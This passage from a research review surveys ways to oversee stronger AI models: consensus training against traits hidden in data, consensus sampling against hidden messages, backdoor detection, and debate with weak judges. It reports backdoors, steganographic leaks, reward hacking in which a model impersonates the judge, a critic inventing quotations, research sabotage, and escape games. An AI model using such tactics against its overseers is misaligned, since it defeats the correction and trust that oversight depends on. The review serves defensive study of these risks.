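When a developer buys data for the same task from several suppliers, all of it should teach the task, but any hidden trait may come from only one supplier. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use this difference to remove traits that nobody has identified. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data, have these models jointly write new replies to all the prompts, and train a fresh student on those replies.

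The models write together one token at a time. In the simplest version, each token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the base model continues a list with 087 in 10% of cases, with 412 in 10% and with something else in 80%. Training one model on one supplier's data raises 087 to 50%, and training a second model on another supplier's data raises 412 to 50%. In both models, the increase comes out of the 80%. Averaging the two models would give each number 30%. Taking the lower probability gives 10%, 10% and 40%, which scales to 17%, 17% and 67%. This removes most of the distortion without anyone having to know which numbers were affected.

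A second version keeps a change from the base model only if all the models moved in the same direction. In a test with two copies of Qwen3-8B, both learned to end replies with a joke, and each also trained on number lists from a teacher model with a strong preference for either pandas or eagles. The final student added a joke to 86% of its replies, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 points above the base model's.

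In a more practical test, four copies of Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified 86–88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad advice in at most 5% of medical replies. One clean copy could block the harm because the rule required all four to agree.

Requiring unanimity can let a single supplier remove a wanted behaviour. When one of four suppliers had left out the jokes, the final joke disappeared from all 128 joint replies. Requiring only three models to agree brought it back in 104 of them. But this looser rule also let through more bad medical advice, which appeared in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 replies when one, two and three models were harmful.

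The method fails if the suppliers share the unwanted trait, which could easily happen without collusion, for instance if they all generated their data with the same popular model. One attacker could also pose as several suppliers. The method has not been tested against attackers who know the rule and adapt to it. The suppliers in the tests were artificial, so it remains unclear whether real datasets differ enough for the method to work.

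Agreement can also limit hidden messages in a model's output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these, divided by the average of all k.
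4. If no output has been accepted after R rounds, return nothing.

The chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average for the s safest models, for any definition of unsafe. The other models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each reply, which is 2 bits when R is 3.

The researchers tested this on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. The ordinary sources had almost no chance of producing an image with a hidden number, so the algorithm never accepted one. It accepted an ordinary image in about half of the rounds. In 30 trials, it returned no image 37% of the time with one round and 0% of the time with four. The test was easy because the third source put all its probability on a single image.

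Long text is much harder for the algorithm because two safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same page, and this difference can grow exponentially with length. The algorithm would then almost always return nothing. It is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Leaks can also add up over many replies.

### Reading activations

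Sometimes a model's activations contain evidence of a signal even when its text does not. A probe can detect this evidence, but it must be trained on examples of what to detect, and the experiments on collusion showed how easily it can learn the wrong cue. Comparing the activations of two models requires no such examples.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences clearly revealed the subject, even with simple tools. This fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that a single steering vector explains much of subliminal learning, since training that adds much the same vector to all of a model's activations should leave a visible difference.

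That finding is consistent with the failure to find a trait in an untrained model's activations as it reads number lists. Training on the lists puts the trait into a student's weights, and the comparison shows what changed.

The traces may be much fainter after ordinary training. Minder and colleagues caution that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be representative of models trained more broadly. In the earlier audit for task-level poisoning, where ordinary examples far outnumbered poisoned ones, comparing activations worked much worse than comparing output probabilities.

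A backdoor is harder to find because the model's activations may look normal until the trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The overseer fine-tunes a public model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor, which those texts don't trigger. The overseer then runs both models on many other prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

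In tests on custom and third-party models, prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also produced large differences. This makes the search easier, because the overseer doesn't have to find the exact trigger. A trigger with no prompts close to it in meaning, such as a random string, would presumably be harder to find. The method also needs a suitable public model and access to the suspect's activations. The theorem on undetectable backdoors means that no efficient inspection of this kind can be certain to catch everything an untrusted supplier might plant.

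### Recording where data came from

Developers would have less need for these methods if they knew which model had produced their data and whether it was trustworthy. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording the source of each dataset and testing the source model directly for unwanted traits. Testing the model is much easier than looking for a trait in number lists, because a preference for dolphins, for example, usually shows up in the model's answers to direct questions. Draganov and colleagues also recommend tracking sources, and auditing both the data as a whole and the finished model. Neither group has measured how much source records would help.

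The record of who wrote each text should also include any model that graded the student or selected the data. A judge can pass on a trait through its scores, and a model can also pass one on through the data it selects. Feng and colleagues describe a method that takes pairs of replies from an existing dataset and keeps those in which an instruction to love owls would most strengthen a model's preference for the better reply. Students trained on the selected pairs came to favour owls, but a developer who checked only who wrote the replies would have found nothing unusual.

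The record should also include how the developer plans to use the data, because the same lists can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. A supplier's trial with 10,000 lists and a high-rank LoRA adapter is weak evidence of what a run with 500,000 lists would do.

Records can be wrong or incomplete, especially for text from the web, where nobody may know which model wrote a page. Testing the source model also finds only the traits that someone thinks to test for. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular trait could use STIFLE on several datasets from that model, but only if the records show which datasets it wrote.

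## Oversight that makes the weaker overseer more able

Replays and source records help an overseer that can't recognise a signal, but they don't make it better at judging difficult answers. Telling the overseer what to check or giving it more time to think can help, but only within the limits of its ability. A more ambitious idea is to have strong models point out what the overseer would miss and challenge each other's claims, so that none can mislead it unopposed.

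### How debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. In many later versions, the judge is a weaker model.

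*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second then disputes a single step, and the argument now depends on which version of a software library the company uses. A judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

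If each round of debate halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds can narrow a million-step calculation down to one step. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, even for complex problems.

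For debate to work with real models, several things have to be true:

- A lie must be harder to defend than to expose. The usual reasoning is that a liar has to stay consistent with everything the judge can check, while its opponent needs only one contradiction.
- The dispute must come down to something the judge can decide correctly. If the judge has a predictable weakness, such as trusting long answers, the debaters can learn to exploit it.
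- The debaters must actually oppose each other. Two copies of a model might cooperate against the judge, or miss the same flaw.
- An honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument without doing far more work than the liar did.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how the need to find the flaw in an argument can make debate fail. They tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

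*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that a person could check may be too long even for the AI to produce. The debaters therefore break the argument into parts and examine only a few of them.

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method on an ordinary computer would find them in a realistic time. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Even if it challenges the right range, its opponent can divide that range into ten smaller ones. This looks the same to the judge as a failed attack on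 a sound argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is to stop requiring the honest side to locate the flaw. In their protocol, a prover argues for an answer and an estimator says how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
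2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these determines whether the original claim comes out true by the estimator's own figures. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error, and loses if it was wrong.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the second and third steps repeat with higher stakes.
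5. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from hiding the flaw from everyone, itself included.

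The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win under two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion that could come up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

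With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to about

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

so wrong answers lower what the prover can earn. This second guarantee doesn't need the argument to be stable. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed by redefining stability.

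The guaranteed reward can be tiny. In the calculation of a million steps, halved at each of 20 levels, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2²¹, about one in two million. The estimator's errors have to be smaller still, and the proof's limit on the estimator's work grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. That alone gives a factor of over four trillion, so checking all million steps would take less work. The protocol saves work only when the argument is much more robust than this.

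If the only available arguments are unstable, an estimator can defeat a true claim by doubting many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore makes obfuscation less dangerous, but it also rejects some correct answers. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, and training might not find one.

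### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Experiments have mostly tested simpler forms of debate. In 2022, short written debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Later tests were more successful when debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win made a model judge more accurate in that setting. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the same pattern in other experiments from that year.

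Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakened when the judge could also read the story, so some of the benefit had come from the quotations rather than from better checking. They therefore gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. In one condition, only the model that had written the answer argued for it. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

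The judge classified each answer as correct or incorrect, on up to 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 1.4 points (not significant) |
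| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

The critic helped where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, because the model tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

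*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, emphasises that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. Five pairings are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but each suggests that the weakest overseers may benefit least.

One critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the pairings where the critic helped, adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On programming, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not close the gap, so the benefit came from independent criticism, not just more text.

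### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement. The judges chose which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after.

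| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human judges' score started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate helped them, but they finished only a little above chance. A single model arguing for one side didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Most of the AI judges began with much higher scores, probably because they had met the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate. The result is encouraging for human judges, but it doesn't show that people make better overseers than models.

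Carro and colleagues also found a possible problem with the premise that lies are harder to defend. They gave panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges opposing beliefs and let them discuss the debate. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This evidence is indirect, because the judges were arguing among themselves and may have been following the majority. But it suggests that truth doesn't automatically have the advantage among copies of one model.

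### What happens when models train to win

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once models train to persuade it, because they can learn its systematic errors, just as a student can learn those of a weak supervisor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stronger model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems and, in the debate condition, also played a critic arguing against them. The judge didn't change during training.

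| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Sustained accuracy matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

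However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved the weakened judge's verdicts, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

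Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those that a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this decline, but selecting the most persuasive critiques had no further measurable effect. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate. The main tests used only 28 questions, too few to rule out small benefits.

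### Breaking the check into parts

A developer can also give an overseer smaller questions without staging a debate. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on AI safety research projects, some of which contained subtle sabotage. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. Using many agents, each assigned to look for one specific kind of sabotage, raised the AUROC by about 0.09, but that was within the noise.

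Presenting an answer in parts isn't enough either. When Kenton's group told the solver to write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. Some problems also appear only when parts are combined, such as the poisoned number lists that had no effect until a developer added clean ones, so an overseer who checked each part separately would approve them all.

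### Signals that are hard to put into words

Debate can reveal a hard-to-find signal if a debater knows about it and can describe it in a way the judge can test. For example, a judge may be unable to tell a pseudorandom string from random digits, but if a debater states the seed, the judge only has to run the generator once to confirm that it produces the string. Similarly, a debater who has worked out that "Sun" means heads can explain the code, and the judge can try it on the notes.

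The number lists are a harder case. Even models that shared the teacher's weights couldn't name the trait from reading them, so debaters who only read the lists would have nothing useful to say. If a debater could train a student on the lists, it could report that the student now prefers wolves, and the judge could repeat the test. But the evidence would then come from the experiment, which a developer could run without a debate.

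A debater may also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. The task was mathematics, where people can usually state their reasons, so the problem could be worse for a judgement based on thousands of faint patterns.

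A debater can report only what it has evidence for, so two debaters that see only the conversation with the leaked address are limited by the same lack of evidence as the judge.

### How oversight changes with the gap in capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and the model trying to get past it has rating H, the overseer's chance of success is

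p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as a deceiver, based on how often it won in each role. They compared these ratings with the model's general capability, measured by a public chatbot leaderboard. They then used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points higher in general capability, with the best number of intermediate overseers.

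| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right 50% of the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. The trends may matter more than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not better deceivers. In Backdoor Code, capability helped deceivers more than overseers, mainly because more of the capable models' backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to notice.

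The games are simple, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. The results are therefore more useful for thinking about oversight than for making forecasts about current systems.

### Would a chain of overseers do better?

A developer could use a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to check the next. Each step is easier than having the weak model oversee a much stronger one directly, but every step has to succeed.

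Suppose the gap is 400 points and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general capability. If checking is no easier than deceiving, oversight across the whole gap in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

Now suppose checking is easier, so that an overseer has a 300-point advantage over a deceiver of equal general capability. With a single step, the overseer is 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of success. With two steps, it is 100 points ahead and has a 64% chance of success at each, so both steps succeed 41% of the time.

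| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

For this gap, two steps beat one only if the head start is more than about 174 points. Chaining therefore helps only when checking is enough easier than deceiving, and too many steps make oversight worse again. A good critic could help by increasing the head start.

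The calculation treats the steps as independent, which may be too optimistic. If the first overseer misses a hidden trait in a model and approves it, that model becomes the next overseer and may pass the trait on through the data it writes or the answers it rewards.
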